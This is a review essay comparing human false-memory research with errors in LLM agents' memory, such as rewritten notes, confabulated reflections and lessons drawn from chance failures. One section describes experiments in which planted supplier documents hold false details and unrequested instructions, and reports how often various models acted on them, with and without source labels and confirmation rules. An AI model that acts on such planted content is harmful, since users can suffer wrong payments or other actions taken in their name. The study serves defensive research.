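Some agents rewrite their entire memory after every action. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *KEEPER*, studied one of these, built on the small model Llama 3.2 3B, as it carried out tasks in text-based simulations of a science lab and a household. At each step:

new memory = model (current subtask, old memory, last action, new observation)

When the model rewrites its memory, its only information about earlier events comes from the old memory and the new observation. If a rewrite drops a fact, later rewrites can restore it only if the agent observes it again. An error in a rewrite becomes part of the next input.

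At one point, the agent's memory recorded that the agent was in the bathroom and that a metal pot contained an unknown substance. The new observation showed that the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. The rewritten memory had the correct location but still included the substance in the pot. This error persisted over the following updates, although each new observation showed an empty pot. The claim eventually became vague and then disappeared, but the memory never recorded that the pot was empty. By then the location was wrong again, although the agent had not left the kitchen.

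An update that can overwrite an old note therefore does not always do so when it should. Choi and colleagues call the survival of an error from one memory to the next "self-consistency bias". Copying from the old memory is enough to explain the error about the pot, but not the error about the location. The memory had already been corrected when the location error came back, so the model must have made the mistake again.

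The case of the pot resembles the continued influence effect more than the misinformation effect, because an early false claim outlasted later true information. But people in the warehouse experiment had a reason to keep relying on the paint and the gas, which explained the fire. The published excerpts don't show that the substance in the pot explained anything. The model had simply received the claim again with every update, in the same place as everything else it was supposed to remember.

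Choi and colleagues chose this episode afterwards to illustrate the problem, so it shows that such errors can occur but not how often. One of the training methods they tested made the model's internal representation of the new memory less sensitive to changes in the old one, and the agent's average score on unfamiliar science tasks rose from 45.2 to 48.6. However, the same weights wrote the memory and chose the actions, and nobody counted the errors in the memories, so the gain may not have come from fewer memory errors. An error count alone would not be enough, because a memory that forgot everything would also carry no errors forward.

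### When an event makes a correct note wrong

Keeping the full record does not guarantee that an agent will use it. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) tested two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, on a task where the agent had to archive every unlocked log file and leave locked files alone. The agent began with a list showing whether each file was locked. From time to time, a background job switched the lock on one file and reported which file had changed, but not whether it was now locked or unlocked. The record was always complete, because the agent could work out the current state from the starting list and the reported switches.

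The models often wrote short notes in their replies, such as "beta.log is unlocked". For each model, Mouseli and Moayedi picked 75 moments when such a note was correct, then announced a switch that locked the file and made the note outdated. They first tested the models without letting them reason before acting. Qwen3-8B tried to move the newly locked file in 31 of the 75 cases and Qwen3.5-9B in 17. When the experimenters removed the notes but left the rest of the history in place, Qwen3-8B made the mistake in only 10 cases.

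The notes helped while they were still correct. When a note recorded that a file was locked and nothing had changed since, keeping the notes reduced attempts to move the file from 19 to 3 for Qwen3-8B and from 10 to 0 for Qwen3.5-9B.

Reasoning before each action made both models respond more to the announcements. The experimenters scored this response from 0, meaning an announcement had no net effect on whether the agent moved the file, to 1, meaning the agent always adjusted correctly. With notes in the history, reasoning raised the score from 0.07 to 0.33 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.11 to 0.31 for Qwen3.5-9B.

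Even so, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 21 of 75 cases. In all 21, the file's lock had also switched earlier, and the model wrongly reasoned that the file was unlocked. When Mouseli and Moayedi numbered the announcements and explained that each was a separate event, such errors fell from 26 to 13 in a fresh run. The model had probably mistaken the new announcement for one it had already counted. People also confuse similar occasions, and distinctive features help them too, but they would have to remember the announcements, while the model had both in front of it.

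The reasoning could also mislead a model. When the experimenters replaced it with reasoning written for a history in which one lock was in a different state, the model acted on that reasoning even though its own history contradicted it. An agent's latest conclusion can therefore have the same effect on it as the misleading question had on the students, even though the original evidence is unchanged a few lines above.

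People, like the model, can fail to check a record that is available to them. Experimenters have found the misinformation effect even in people who could replay the original video, and even when the video was cued to the moment that would have corrected them. Asking the model for reasoning helps because the history is still in its context window. It could not help an agent whose memory store had overwritten the request for Tuesday.

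### Withdrawing one reason for a conclusion

A correction sometimes removes a reason for a belief without showing that the belief is false. Suppose two delivery records and an email from a client lead an agent to believe that the client prefers Friday delivery. If the supplier discovers that the records belong to another client, the agent should stop relying on them but keep the belief, because the email still supports it. Without the email, the agent should drop the belief.

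Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested whether ten open-weight models could tell these situations apart. In the simplest task, a model had to choose the candidate who had priority or, if nobody did, the one with the highest score. In one example, candidates A, B and C scored 7, 9 and 5, and B had priority. Every model chose correctly at this stage. The experimenters then withdrew B's priority and asked again. B was still the right answer because it had the highest score. In other cases another candidate had a higher score, so the answer had to change.

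The models were right 93.1 per cent of the time when the answer had to change, but only 46.7 per cent when it should have stayed the same. In the latter cases, they often dropped the conclusion along with the reason for it. Letting them write a short explanation first raised accuracy in these cases to 74.5 per cent. Some of the explanations show how the models still went wrong. After a candidate lost priority, the model left it out of the comparison and chose the better of the other two.

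On two sets of logic problems, models were also worse at keeping a justified answer than at changing an unjustified one. On a set of stories about people and objects changing places, however, models without an explanation did better at keeping answers. They were right in 64.5 per cent of the cases where the answer should stay the same and 56.4 per cent of those where it should change. The tendency to discard too much is therefore common but depends on the task.

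Instructions to consider the remaining evidence raised accuracy by an average of only 3.2 percentage points in the cases where the answer should stay the same. Training on examples of a task helped much more with that task, but improvements on other tasks were modest and uneven.

These models often give up a conclusion that other evidence still supports, which seems to be the opposite of the mistake people make in the warehouse experiment, where they keep using a statement after its correction. But the two experiments also used different tasks. Johnson and Seifert looked for traces of a false statement in open answers about a story, while Park and colleagues told the models explicitly what to withdraw and asked for a single choice. The same models might well keep mentioning the paint and the gas if they had to explain the fire.

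An agent with a long-term store can make both mistakes. It may drop the Friday preference when it reads that the delivery records were wrong, even though the client's email is in the same context window. Or an engineer may delete the records but leave an older note, "booked Friday, as client prefers", in the store. A later session that reads this note will keep booking Fridays because no correction has reached it.

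## False records that people and agents make themselves

In the misinformation experiments, the false detail came from someone else, such as the questionnaire's writer, but many of an agent's false notes come from the agent itself. The closest human parallels are experiments in which people invent an answer and later remember it as fact, or read an altered record and mistake it for their own.

### Answers invented on demand

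*Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, who has memory problems from damage to the frontal part of his brain. He has been married for 30 years, but when someone asks how long, he says four months. When asked how he can already have four children, he falsely says they are adopted. He isn't lying, because he believes his answers. He is filling gaps in his memory with whatever seems plausible, which psychologists call confabulation.

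Experimenters can produce something similar in healthy people by not letting them say "I don't know". *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* describes the first experiment on "forced confabulation". Children and adults watched a film clip and answered questions about it. Some questions had no true answer, such as what someone had stolen when nobody had stolen anything. One group had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, while the other answered only when they were sure. A week later, both groups said which details they had talked about and which they had seen. People who have to guess in such experiments tend to remember some of their inventions as part of the film.

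In *Interviewing Witnesses* (Zaragoza, Payment and colleagues, 2001), adults watched a video and then had to invent answers in a face-to-face interview. The interviewer confirmed some of the inventions as correct and met the others with a neutral "O.K." A week later, people falsely remembered things they had knowingly made up, and confirmation made this more common. Because an interviewer may know what the video showed, confirmation is a reason to believe an answer, but not to remember seeing it.

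In *Inventing stories*, Chrobak and Zaragoza (2008) had witnesses to a film make up entire events. Some witnesses later included these events when they described the film in their own words, so the error doesn't depend on a test question that mentions the invented detail.

The source-monitoring framework offers an explanation for why people mistake their own guesses for memories. To answer a question about a theft that never happened, a person has to picture a thief, an object and a place. That picture resembles a memory of something seen, and the person may still remember it after forgetting that it was a guess.

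### Altered answers and altered lists

An agent does not remember writing its notes, so it is also like a person reading a record of their own earlier answers. Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017), in *Self-delivered misinformation*, tested what happens when someone tampers with such a record. They showed 54 volunteers a four-minute film of a kidnapping, then asked them to mark on a line how far they agreed with 20 statements, such as "The older man wears glasses". While each volunteer was busy, an experimenter peeled off a sticker bearing some of the marks and forged new ones underneath. Another experimenter then read out the answers, including three forged ones, and asked the volunteer to explain them.

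Three volunteers objected that the answers were not theirs, and five more voiced suspicion at the end. Volunteers corrected 61 per cent of the forged answers and accepted the other 39 per cent. They could correct an answer without suspecting a trick, and often apologised for having misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the line. Their corrections were not always accurate, as 64 per cent of the new marks lay closer to the forged answer than the original mark had.

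The volunteers then answered questions about the same details. Where they had accepted a forgery, 68 per cent of their answers had moved towards it, whereas 19 per cent of untouched answers had changed. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the forgeries, because people may accept a forgery most readily where their memory is weak, and weak memories are likely to change anyway. A fairer comparison would include the forged answers that people corrected. The published totals imply that volunteers accepted 40 of the 92 forged answers in this analysis, so at least 30 per cent of all forged answers changed, even if none of the corrected ones did. That is still more than 19 per cent, but the difference may be much smaller than the one between 68 and 19 per cent. The test also followed immediately, so some people may have been standing by an answer they had just defended.

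How often people accept an altered record varies widely, as earlier studies that Stille and colleagues review also show.

| Altered record | Alterations accepted |
|---|---|
| Choice of photo of a stranger they had just met | 41% |
| Answers about the kidnapping film | 39% |
| Answers about their own past misconduct | 10% |
| Choice of photo of a person in a filmed crime | 0–6% |

In the misconduct study, the experimenter took the questionnaire out of the room for ten minutes, which may have made people suspicious. The volunteers in the kidnapping study could see the questionnaire the whole time.

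Kevin Cochran, a student of Elizabeth Loftus, found that altered records could also change whom witnesses identified. His team showed people slides of a crime online, asked what they remembered and later showed them their own answers, some of them altered. The first experiment, described in Scientific American's *Picture this*, had 186 participants. Their answers changed on the altered details but not on the others. In the second experiment, people picked a suspect from a line-up. According to Stille and colleagues, 54 per cent of those who did not notice the alteration later changed their choice, and 57 per cent of these changes matched the altered record. About 31 per cent of those who did not notice therefore adopted a choice they had never made. Cochran calls this memory blindness in *Consequences of Choice Blindness on Memory* (2015).

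A saved list is even closer to an agent's notes. In *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation*, Risko, Kelly and colleagues (2019) let people save information they would have to recall, then secretly changed what they had saved. People rarely noticed. When the experimenters had inserted an extra item, people often learned it along with the rest and later remembered it as genuine. In *Reducing the Perceived Reliability of an External Store Reduces Susceptibility*, Pereira, Kelly and Risko found that people were harder to mislead when they considered the list less reliable.

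Writing a list can lead to false memories even if nobody tampers with it. In Lu, Kelly and Risko's *Cognitive offloading increases false recall*, people wrote down words that were all related to one missing word, like the lists that make people remember hearing "needle". They falsely recalled the missing word more often when they had expected to have the list at the test, perhaps because they made less effort to remember the words.

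People in these experiments could compare the record with their own memory, however poor, but an agent with fixed weights has no separate memory of what it wrote. It can notice that somebody altered its note between sessions only if the note is implausible or contradicts other text in its context window.

### A mug, a tomato and fourteen failures

An agent's notes can be wrong even if nobody has tampered with them. In the Reflexion method, an agent that fails a task writes a short account of what went wrong and reads it before trying again. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) examined public logs of a Reflexion agent in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a long-outdated OpenAI model. It had up to 15 attempts at each of 134 chores, and 50 of the chores required at least one reflection.

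Dixit and colleagues measured how often the agent repeated itself:

repetition rate = near-copies of earlier reflections / all reflections after the first

A reflection is a near-copy if its wording scores at least 0.85 for similarity to an earlier one on a standard measure of text similarity. If an agent writes eight reflections and five of the last seven are near-copies, its repetition rate is 5/7, or 0.71. Dixit and colleagues call the memory "frozen" when this rate is 0.5 or higher, as it was for 16 of the 50 chores.

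They then checked whether the reflections named the object that each chore involved, and none of the 121 reflections for the 16 frozen chores did. For one chore, putting a cool mug in the coffee machine, all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. The simulation gave the agent the correct task again at the start of every attempt. Dixit and colleagues conclude that the agent invented a different task after its first attempt and kept pursuing it. They call this "memory confabulation" and, citing research on people, treat it as a failure of reality monitoring.

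The measures are too crude to fully support the conclusion. A repeated reflection may be correct, and advice such as "look in the drawers first" can be sound without naming the mug. Repetition rates correlated strongly with the number of attempts (0.81), partly because an agent that fails more often writes more reflections and has more text to repeat.

The tomato may also have a simpler explanation. Dixit and colleagues took the correct object from the name of each chore's file, not from the instructions in the logs. If the files and logs were mismatched, the agent may have been writing sensibly about the chore it was actually given. The paper describes no check for this, and one would be desirable given a result of exactly 0 out of 121.

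### The same chores without memory

Frozen reflections might cause failure, or hard chores might cause both failure and repetition. To test this, Dixit and colleagues ran the 16 chores again and wiped the agent's memory before each of up to ten attempts. The agent solved two chores on its first attempt, compared with seven and eight attempts in the original logs; both involved examining an object under a lamp. It failed the other 14 even without its reflections, which suggests that they were too hard for the model and that memory was not the main problem.

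Even this result is uncertain, because the paper contradicts itself about the original runs. It reports that the 16 chores took 2 to 14 attempts to solve, but also counts all 16 as unsolved. If the agent did solve them, the 14 chores were within its ability, and its reflections may even have helped. A mismatch between files and logs could also explain this, since the old and new runs would then involve different chores. At face value, the test shows that false reflections caused delay in 2 of 16 cases.

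GPT-4o mini, a newer model that is now also old, named the right object in all 142 of its reflections. It still solved only two of the chores, and its repetition rate was 0.53, not far below the older model's 0.64. It also made a new kind of mistake on one chore, where it wrote reflections as numbered advice and then entered similar advice as a command. The simulation returned "Nothing happens" at every step for nine attempts in a row.

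Dixit and colleagues blame uninformative feedback, because an agent that learns only that it failed has to guess which of its many steps was wrong. They therefore wrote a program that listed the commands that had done nothing and the ones the agent had repeated, and they added this list to each reflection prompt. The repetition rate fell to 0.10, and 86 per cent of reflections named the right object. But the prompt also restated the task, so the agent could have copied the object's name from it. The agent solved three of the 16 chores, one more than without memory.

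Programming tasks offer evidence that does not depend on the file names in ALFWorld. In these tasks, tests show the agent which case its code got wrong, but memory froze on 4 of 23 problems. On one of them, the agent wrote nine times that its search failed to update its limits, but never identified the input that made the search run forever. Putting the failed test and the error type directly into the reflection prompt left the number of solved problems at two out of four. On the two problems where the agent still wrote reflections, it named the error in every reflection, yet the repetition rate rose from 0.50 to 0.75 and 1.00. More specific feedback can therefore make a diagnosis more accurate without making the agent try anything new.

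### Lessons drawn from bad luck

A good decision can fail by chance, and an agent that has to explain the failure may write a lesson advising against that decision. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this with 11 current models on 256 invented office tasks.

In one sample task, an agent exports sales records every night with one of two tools. The first tool succeeded in 202 of its last 240 logged runs and the second in 145 of 240. The agent picks the first tool, which fails with a temporary error. This failure lowers its success rate from 84.2 to 83.8 per cent, still far above the second tool's 60.4 per cent.

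The model then wrote a lesson from the failed run, using instructions from ReasoningBank, a system that turns an agent's past runs into advice. The instruction for failed runs is to consider why the run failed and how to prevent a repeat. In a new session, the same model saw the full log, the result of the last run and the lesson, then chose a tool for the next run. It chose the worse tool 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent both when the lesson came from a successful run and when an irrelevant fact replaced the lesson.

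Six models accounted for most of the effect. The table shows how often these models chose the worse tool after a chance failure. The neutral instruction was the same after success and failure, and included a direction to say so if nothing needed to change.

| Model | Irrelevant fact | Lesson, failure instruction | Lesson, neutral instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.3% | 39.1% | 6.6% |
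| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 27.7% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 0.0% | 16.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 12.5% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 12.5% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.0% | 10.5% | 6.3% |

Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in this comparison. In one lesson, Opus described a single failure as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna showed small effects.

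Choosing the worse tool was not always a clear mistake, because a recent failure can be a sign that a tool is currently broken. The effect was about 18 percentage points when the log did not rule this out, and about 4 points when the log included a statement that failures were independent. But the lesson should not have changed the choice in either case, because it added no evidence about the tools beyond the log and the last result.

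The lesson had little effect by itself. When the agent read it after a successful run, it chose the worse tool only 0.2 per cent of the time. An agent that read it after a failure read about the same failure twice, in the report and in the lesson, so repetition may have contributed. In three lessons that Nakayashiki prints, the advice was to switch tools after an error during a run. The agent in the later session applied this advice to its first choice of tool in a new run, before any error had occurred. An agent reading a note can thus drop a condition that the note still states.

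Good luck had hardly any effect. After the worse tool succeeded by chance, agents chose it again 0.4 per cent of the time with the lesson and 0.3 per cent with the irrelevant fact. The wording of the instructions may explain why good luck and bad luck had different effects, since only the failure instruction implies that something went wrong. Another possible explanation is that, after a lucky success, the log still contained evidence against the worse tool.

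### Errors that return in new lessons

Suppose the supplier's agent books ten Friday deliveries because of its note that the client prefers Fridays, and nobody complains. An engineer then discovers that the note was a guess and deletes it, but the delivery log still shows ten successful Friday deliveries. When the agent next searches the log for useful patterns, it may write the same note again.

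Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this "error reproduction". The agent acts on a false rule, its actions enter the record, and it derives the rule again from the record. The ten deliveries did take place, so the log contains no false entry to correct, but it is still misleading because the agent never tried another day.

Wang and colleagues tested a design that interrupts part of this cycle. Their agent keeps records of its attempts. When useful, it derives advice from them for the current task, then discards the advice. They compared this agent with a version that stored the advice for later tasks. The table gives success rates on new tasks.

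| Model and task | Advice discarded | Advice kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, household chores | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, online shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household chores | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, online shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding advice helped in every case, but this does not show that old errors were returning in new advice. To look for that, Wang and colleagues traced which stored rules the agent had read before each attempt and which new rules it later derived from the record of that attempt. They flagged a rule as suspect if the agent did at least 5 percentage points worse on tasks where it had retrieved the rule. In most of the six settings, rules descended from a suspect rule were more likely to be suspect themselves, by as much as 55 percentage points. But difficult tasks could produce the same pattern, because a rule that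 the agent retrieves mainly for hard tasks will look harmful, and so will any rule it derives from those tasks. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the result as an association.

Wrong advice also did little immediate damage. On 30 tasks from another set of tests, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23 per cent of the time without advice, 40 per cent with correct rules and 20 per cent with wrong ones. It therefore completed about one fewer task with wrong rules than with no advice. In a shopping test, Wang and colleagues gave a permanent set of rules, vetted by GPT-5.5, to the agent that normally discarded its advice. Its success rate fell from 56 to 44 per cent. Some of the harm from keeping advice may therefore come from applying a reasonable rule to the wrong task.

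### What starts a false record and what keeps it going

An interviewer who won't accept "I don't know" and a prompt to explain why a run failed both require an explanation that the available evidence may not support. In the first forced-confabulation experiment, the control group could leave questions unanswered, and Nakayashiki's neutral instruction allowed a model to conclude that nothing needed to change. Across all 11 models, that instruction lowered the rate of worse choices from 11.6 to 3.1 per cent. It also removed the assumption of failure, so the permission to change nothing may not account for the whole drop. Still, at this level of description, people and agents seem to share a cause of false records, and the same remedy makes sense for both.

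Witnesses and agents differ in how they come to treat an invention as fact. Witnesses know they are guessing when they answer, and their false memories develop later. An agent may never have marked its diagnosis as a guess, in which case its error doesn't depend on forgetting that it guessed. Its note also doesn't need vivid imagery to be convincing, so the vividness of an imagined scene should help predict a witness's error but not an agent's.

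The human and agent cases also differ in the role of feedback. Zaragoza and her colleagues strengthened people's false memories by telling them they were right, whereas the programming agent kept its diagnosis even though it failed every time. Self-reinforcement, the tendency of language models to repeat sentences already in the context window, may explain this, but Dixit and colleagues did not test that explanation.

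Stille's volunteers caught most of the forged answers because they could still remember the film. For an agent, the nearest equivalent to that memory is the original record of what happened. The tool log, for example, kept most of Nakayashiki's agents on the better tool. However, a log of the agent's own Friday bookings would only confirm its guess.

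## Warnings, source labels and independent checks

Suppose the clerk who remembers the client asking for Friday is about to book the delivery when a colleague mentions that the carrier's emails often contain mistakes. The clerk may think back to the phone call and recall that the client said Tuesday. An agent given the same warning can also find the right day if its notes still include the client's request, but not if the carrier's email has replaced it.

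If a remedy helps both people and agents under the same conditions, and fails for both under the same conditions, their errors probably have similar causes. Showing only that the remedy helps both is weaker evidence of this.

### Warning people after the misinformation

*How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect* (Blank and Launay, 2014) combined 25 papers in which people were warned after the misinformation, immediately before the memory test. They had already taken in the false details, so the warning could only change how they searched their memory or what they chose to report. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers in studies that compared people with and without a warning.

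| | Details the later account got wrong | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 51.5 | 74.7 |
| Warning | 63.3 | 71.4 |

The warning reduced the misinformation effect from 23 percentage points to 8, mostly by improving answers about details that were wrong in the account. The small drop for other details was not statistically reliable.

These better answers suggest that many people still had the original detail in memory. On a two-option test, people could also find the right answer just by rejecting the suggested one. But few of the studies used such a test, and the effect that remained after a warning was about the same when people had to recall the detail themselves.

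Blank and Launay found no reliable difference between warnings that the account might contain errors and warnings that stated it did or even named the false detail. Discrediting the person who gave the account didn't help more than other warnings either. Explaining the purpose and method of the experiment before the test worked better, leaving no detectable misinformation effect. But only three papers used this method, and its advantage became borderline in a more cautious analysis. Results also varied a good deal between studies. Higham et al. (2017) list some in which a warning eliminated the effect and others in which the effect remained strong.

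General warnings did not reliably change the illusory truth effect, probably because people reading obscure trivia have little to check a statement against. Witnesses, by contrast, can check a statement against their own memory of the event.

### When the occasions are alike

That memory is less useful if the witness has seen several similar events. In Smołka and Rubínová (2026), *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, 298 people watched four short videos of surveillance missions, each with its own location and equipment. They then heard a supposed fellow agent describe the first mission and get some details wrong. For example, if that mission took place in a station café, the agent might mention a university building, which was in another mission, or a coach station, which was in none. Before the test, half the participants read that reports can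 contain mistakes and that they should rely on their own memory of the first mission.

The warning did not increase the number of correct answers on any of three memory tests. It reduced acceptance of false details only on the multiple-choice test, and the reduction was reliable only for details that had not appeared in any of the missions.

| False detail (multiple-choice test) | Chosen without a warning | Chosen with a warning |
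|---|---|---|
| From none of the missions | 24.5% | 15.5% |
| From another mission | 17% | 15.5% |

The source-monitoring framework can explain this. People who remember seeing the university building did see it, so they cannot tell from the vividness of the memory that it belongs to a different mission. The warning was also mild, which may have weakened its overall effect.

Some evidence suggested that the warning made people less overconfident, even where it did not change their answers. *Sensitization instructions can reduce the misinformation effect* (2024) also reports lower overconfidence and a smaller misinformation effect.

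A clerk who speaks to the same client every week is in a similar position. If the clerk remembers "Friday" from a call about a different order, distrusting the carrier's emails will not help. An agent can avoid this confusion if each note includes the date and order number, much as numbering the announcements helped the models track locked files.

### Warning people beforehand

A warning given before the misinformation can also change how people take it in. Karanian, Thomas and Race (2024), in *Warning before misinformation exposure modulates memory encoding*, showed people a silent 22-minute burglary scene from a film, then played them a spoken summary while scanning their brains. Before the summary, the researchers warned 21 people that its source was uncertain and told them to base their answers only on the film. Another 22 received no warning.

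On the final test, the warned group answered 59 per cent of the questions about misleading details correctly, compared with 37 per cent in the other group. The warned group chose the false detail 29 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent in the other group. The warning did not reliably lower accuracy on other details.

The warned group showed more activity in a right frontal brain area that earlier studies link to storing sources when they heard false details, but not when they heard accurate ones. A left frontal area was less active in this group throughout the summary. Karanian and colleagues suggest that warned people paid less attention to the summary overall but took more note of the source when a detail contradicted the film.

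This interpretation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect because the same brain area can take part in many kinds of thinking. People with more activity in the right-hand area also answered more accurately, but that correlation was calculated across both groups combined. Since the warned group was higher on both measures, the difference between the groups could account for some of the correlation.

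An earlier analysis of the same experiment covered the final test and included people who heard the warning only after the summary. During that test, people who had been warned had more activity in visual areas of the brain and less in auditory areas, which suggests that they were recalling more of the film and less of the summary. A warning beforehand can therefore act at both stages. Karanian and colleagues see their results as evidence against the idea that misinformation overwrites memories. The results show that some original details survived, but others could still have been lost.

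Warnings are less useful against altered records of people's own choices. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, witnesses who learned that procedural errors can occur were no more likely to notice that someone had changed their line-up choice, though those who did notice did so sooner.

Similarly, an instruction that is present when an agent reads a document can affect what the agent writes in its notes, but one that arrives weeks later can affect only how the agent uses the notes and records that remain.

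### Source labels on an agent's notes

A label can give an agent a lasting warning about a note. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) studied how six current models used such labels while working as an office assistant through 60 simulated sessions. The assistant had to remember details such as the account for paying a supplier. The user stated 20 of these details directly, and another 15 correct details appeared only in outside documents, such as a supplier's email. Other documents contained false details or instructions that the user had never given. In later sessions, the user asked the assistant either to take an action, such as paying an invoice, or only to prepare a draft.

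In one condition, the notes did not record their source. In another, each note had a visible label that marked it as trusted if it came from the user and untrusted if the model had written it after reading an outside document. The label also identified the document. In the last condition, software outside the model enforced rules based on these labels. It required the user's confirmation before an untrusted note could lead to an action, and it never merged trusted notes with untrusted ones.

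Each model met 150 misleading items over five runs. The table shows the percentage that led to a wrong action.

| Model | No labels | Visible labels | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93 | 67 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Visible labels reduced wrong actions to 0 or 1 per cent for four models. Haiku took few wrong actions even without labels, mainly because it stored only 6 per cent of the misleading items. The best evidence that labels help therefore comes from Sonnet, Luna and Gemini.

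Llama could evidently use the labels too. When models had a trusted and an untrusted note about the same detail and used one, they used the trusted note in all 990 cases, including Llama's 182. But when only untrusted notes were available, Llama acted on them in 347 of 349 cases and Terra in 145 of 214, while Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never did in 566 cases. Llama seems to have used the labels to choose between notes but not to decide whether a note was good enough to act on.

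Some models, like people, were less careful when the stakes were lower. Sonnet never acted on an untrusted note alone, but it used such a note in 74 of 156 drafts.

### The cost of distrust

Motwani also ran the simulation without any misleading documents to measure how much the labels and rules interfered with ordinary work. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model completed correctly without involving the user.

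| Model | No labels | Visible labels | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100 | 93 | 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100 | 75 | 86 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95 | 82 | 86 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 98 | 90 | 86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100 | 70 | 86 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89 | 75 | 86 |

With enforced rules, all six models ended up at 86 per cent because of how the simulation worked. The system had to ask the user about each of the 15 correct details from outside the first time an action depended on it. It then stored the answer as the user's own statement and did not need to ask again, so questions were needed for 15 of 105 requests, or 14 per cent. The number of questions therefore depends on how many outside facts an agent uses, not on how often it uses them.

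Visible labels without the rules hurt the careful models more, because during consolidation the system regularly merged notes about the same detail and gave the result the lowest trust level among them. If the user had confirmed a supplier's account but the store still held a note from the supplier's email, the merged note became untrusted and the model asked again. Of Gemini's 155 exchanges with the user, 80 were about something the user had already supplied. Untrusted notes also expired after 20 sessions, so the user's own statement could be lost when a merged note expired.

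People can make a similar mistake. Smołka and Rubínová describe earlier experiments in which warned witnesses rejected correct details because the discredited source had also mentioned them. They did not find this effect in the main analysis of their own study. The agents' mistake came from a fixed merging rule, and keeping trusted and untrusted notes apart eliminated the mistake.

Enforcement also relies on the user. The simulated user approved a false detail one time in ten, which accounts for all of Llama's remaining errors. When the user approved false details half the time, Llama's error rate rose to 15 per cent. The simulated user was otherwise ideal and always knew the right answer, but real users may not know it or may approve requests out of habit. The misleading documents were also simple, so more sophisticated ones might cause more errors.

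Labels made it easier to remove false items at the end of each run, when Motwani tried to delete everything that came from a misleading document. No false items remained with labels. Without them, between 67 and 93 per cent of the stored items remained, depending on the model, because the notes did not show which document they came from. The deletion may also have removed correct notes, since one label covered everything the model wrote after reading a document in the same session, but Motwani did not count these.

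### Why a simple tag worked less well

Kwon's "unverified" tag seemed much less useful than Motwani's labels, possibly because Kwon tested older models. Developers now train models to give less authority to content that arrives through tools. Motwani suggests this training may explain why labels work on some models, but did not test it. In both studies, though, the warnings worked on the Claude models and mostly failed on the Llama models.

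The labels also differed. Kwon put the same tag on correct and incorrect notes, so the tag gave the agent no reason to prefer one note to another. Motwani's labels separated the user's statements from outside documents, and this distinction mattered most when both were available.

The tasks may matter just as much. Kwon's agent had only one note about Alice, so heeding the tag meant passing the decision to someone else. Motwani's agent often had the user's own statement, and when it didn't, it could ask a user who always knew the answer. When it had only outside information, its labels had the same weakness as Kwon's tag, because they marked both correct and false details from suppliers as untrusted, and the careful models asked about both.

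### Notes linked to their evidence

A link to the original record lets an agent check a note without asking the user. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), the notes were lessons from past tasks, each linked to a summary of why the attempt succeeded or failed and to the full record of that attempt. The agent received all the lessons at the start of a new task, with instructions to follow the links if a lesson lacked detail, conflicted with another lesson or came from a failed attempt, or if an action failed.

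The agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and did eight sets of tasks, including household chores, customer service and crafting in Minecraft. It scored 79.5 on average without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with linked lessons. Links also reduced the harm from memory. Of the tasks the agent had usually solved without memory, it failed 6.5 per cent with the lessons alone and 4.5 per cent with links. However, it failed 9.7 per cent of them when it tried again without memory, so much of this failure is due to chance.

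In one crafting task, a lesson from a failed attempt wrongly ruled out a method that another lesson recommended. The agent with links opened the record of the successful attempt, saw that the method worked and completed the task. The agent with only the lessons followed the wrong one and failed.

Lessons from failed attempts were generally the riskiest, as one might expect from Nakayashiki's work on bad luck. When the agent had only these lessons, without links, it failed 9.3 per cent of the crafting tasks it had usually solved without memory. Links reduced this to 7.1 per cent. On science tasks, links reduced failures only from 9.4 to 8.9 per cent.

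The evidence itself may not explain all of the improvement, because the version without links also lacked the instruction to check. In the household, science and crafting tasks, the agent with links did better even in attempts where it never opened a record. It reported using fewer lessons in those attempts, so the instruction may have made it more selective. Opening the records was associated with a further gain, especially after something had gone wrong, but the agent chose when to open them, so the records may not have caused that gain.

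Linked lessons cost about 17 per cent more per task than lessons alone. Lee and colleagues include every lesson in the prompt, so the prompt grows as lessons are added. A larger memory would need a search, which might miss the relevant lesson. Nobody has yet shown that the method works as well for facts about a client as for lessons about tasks.

### Comparing a note with the log

People can check a memory against the original words only if someone recorded them. If an agent's system keeps a verbatim log, an engineer can compare each note with its source. For the note "client prefers Friday delivery", the log might show that the client asked for Tuesday, that the agent guessed the preference from two deliveries, or that the client said "probably Friday". The note is misleading in all three cases, but each points to a different fault in the memory system. This check is reliable only if the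 agent cannot edit the log and each note keeps a reference to its source passage, even after consolidation.

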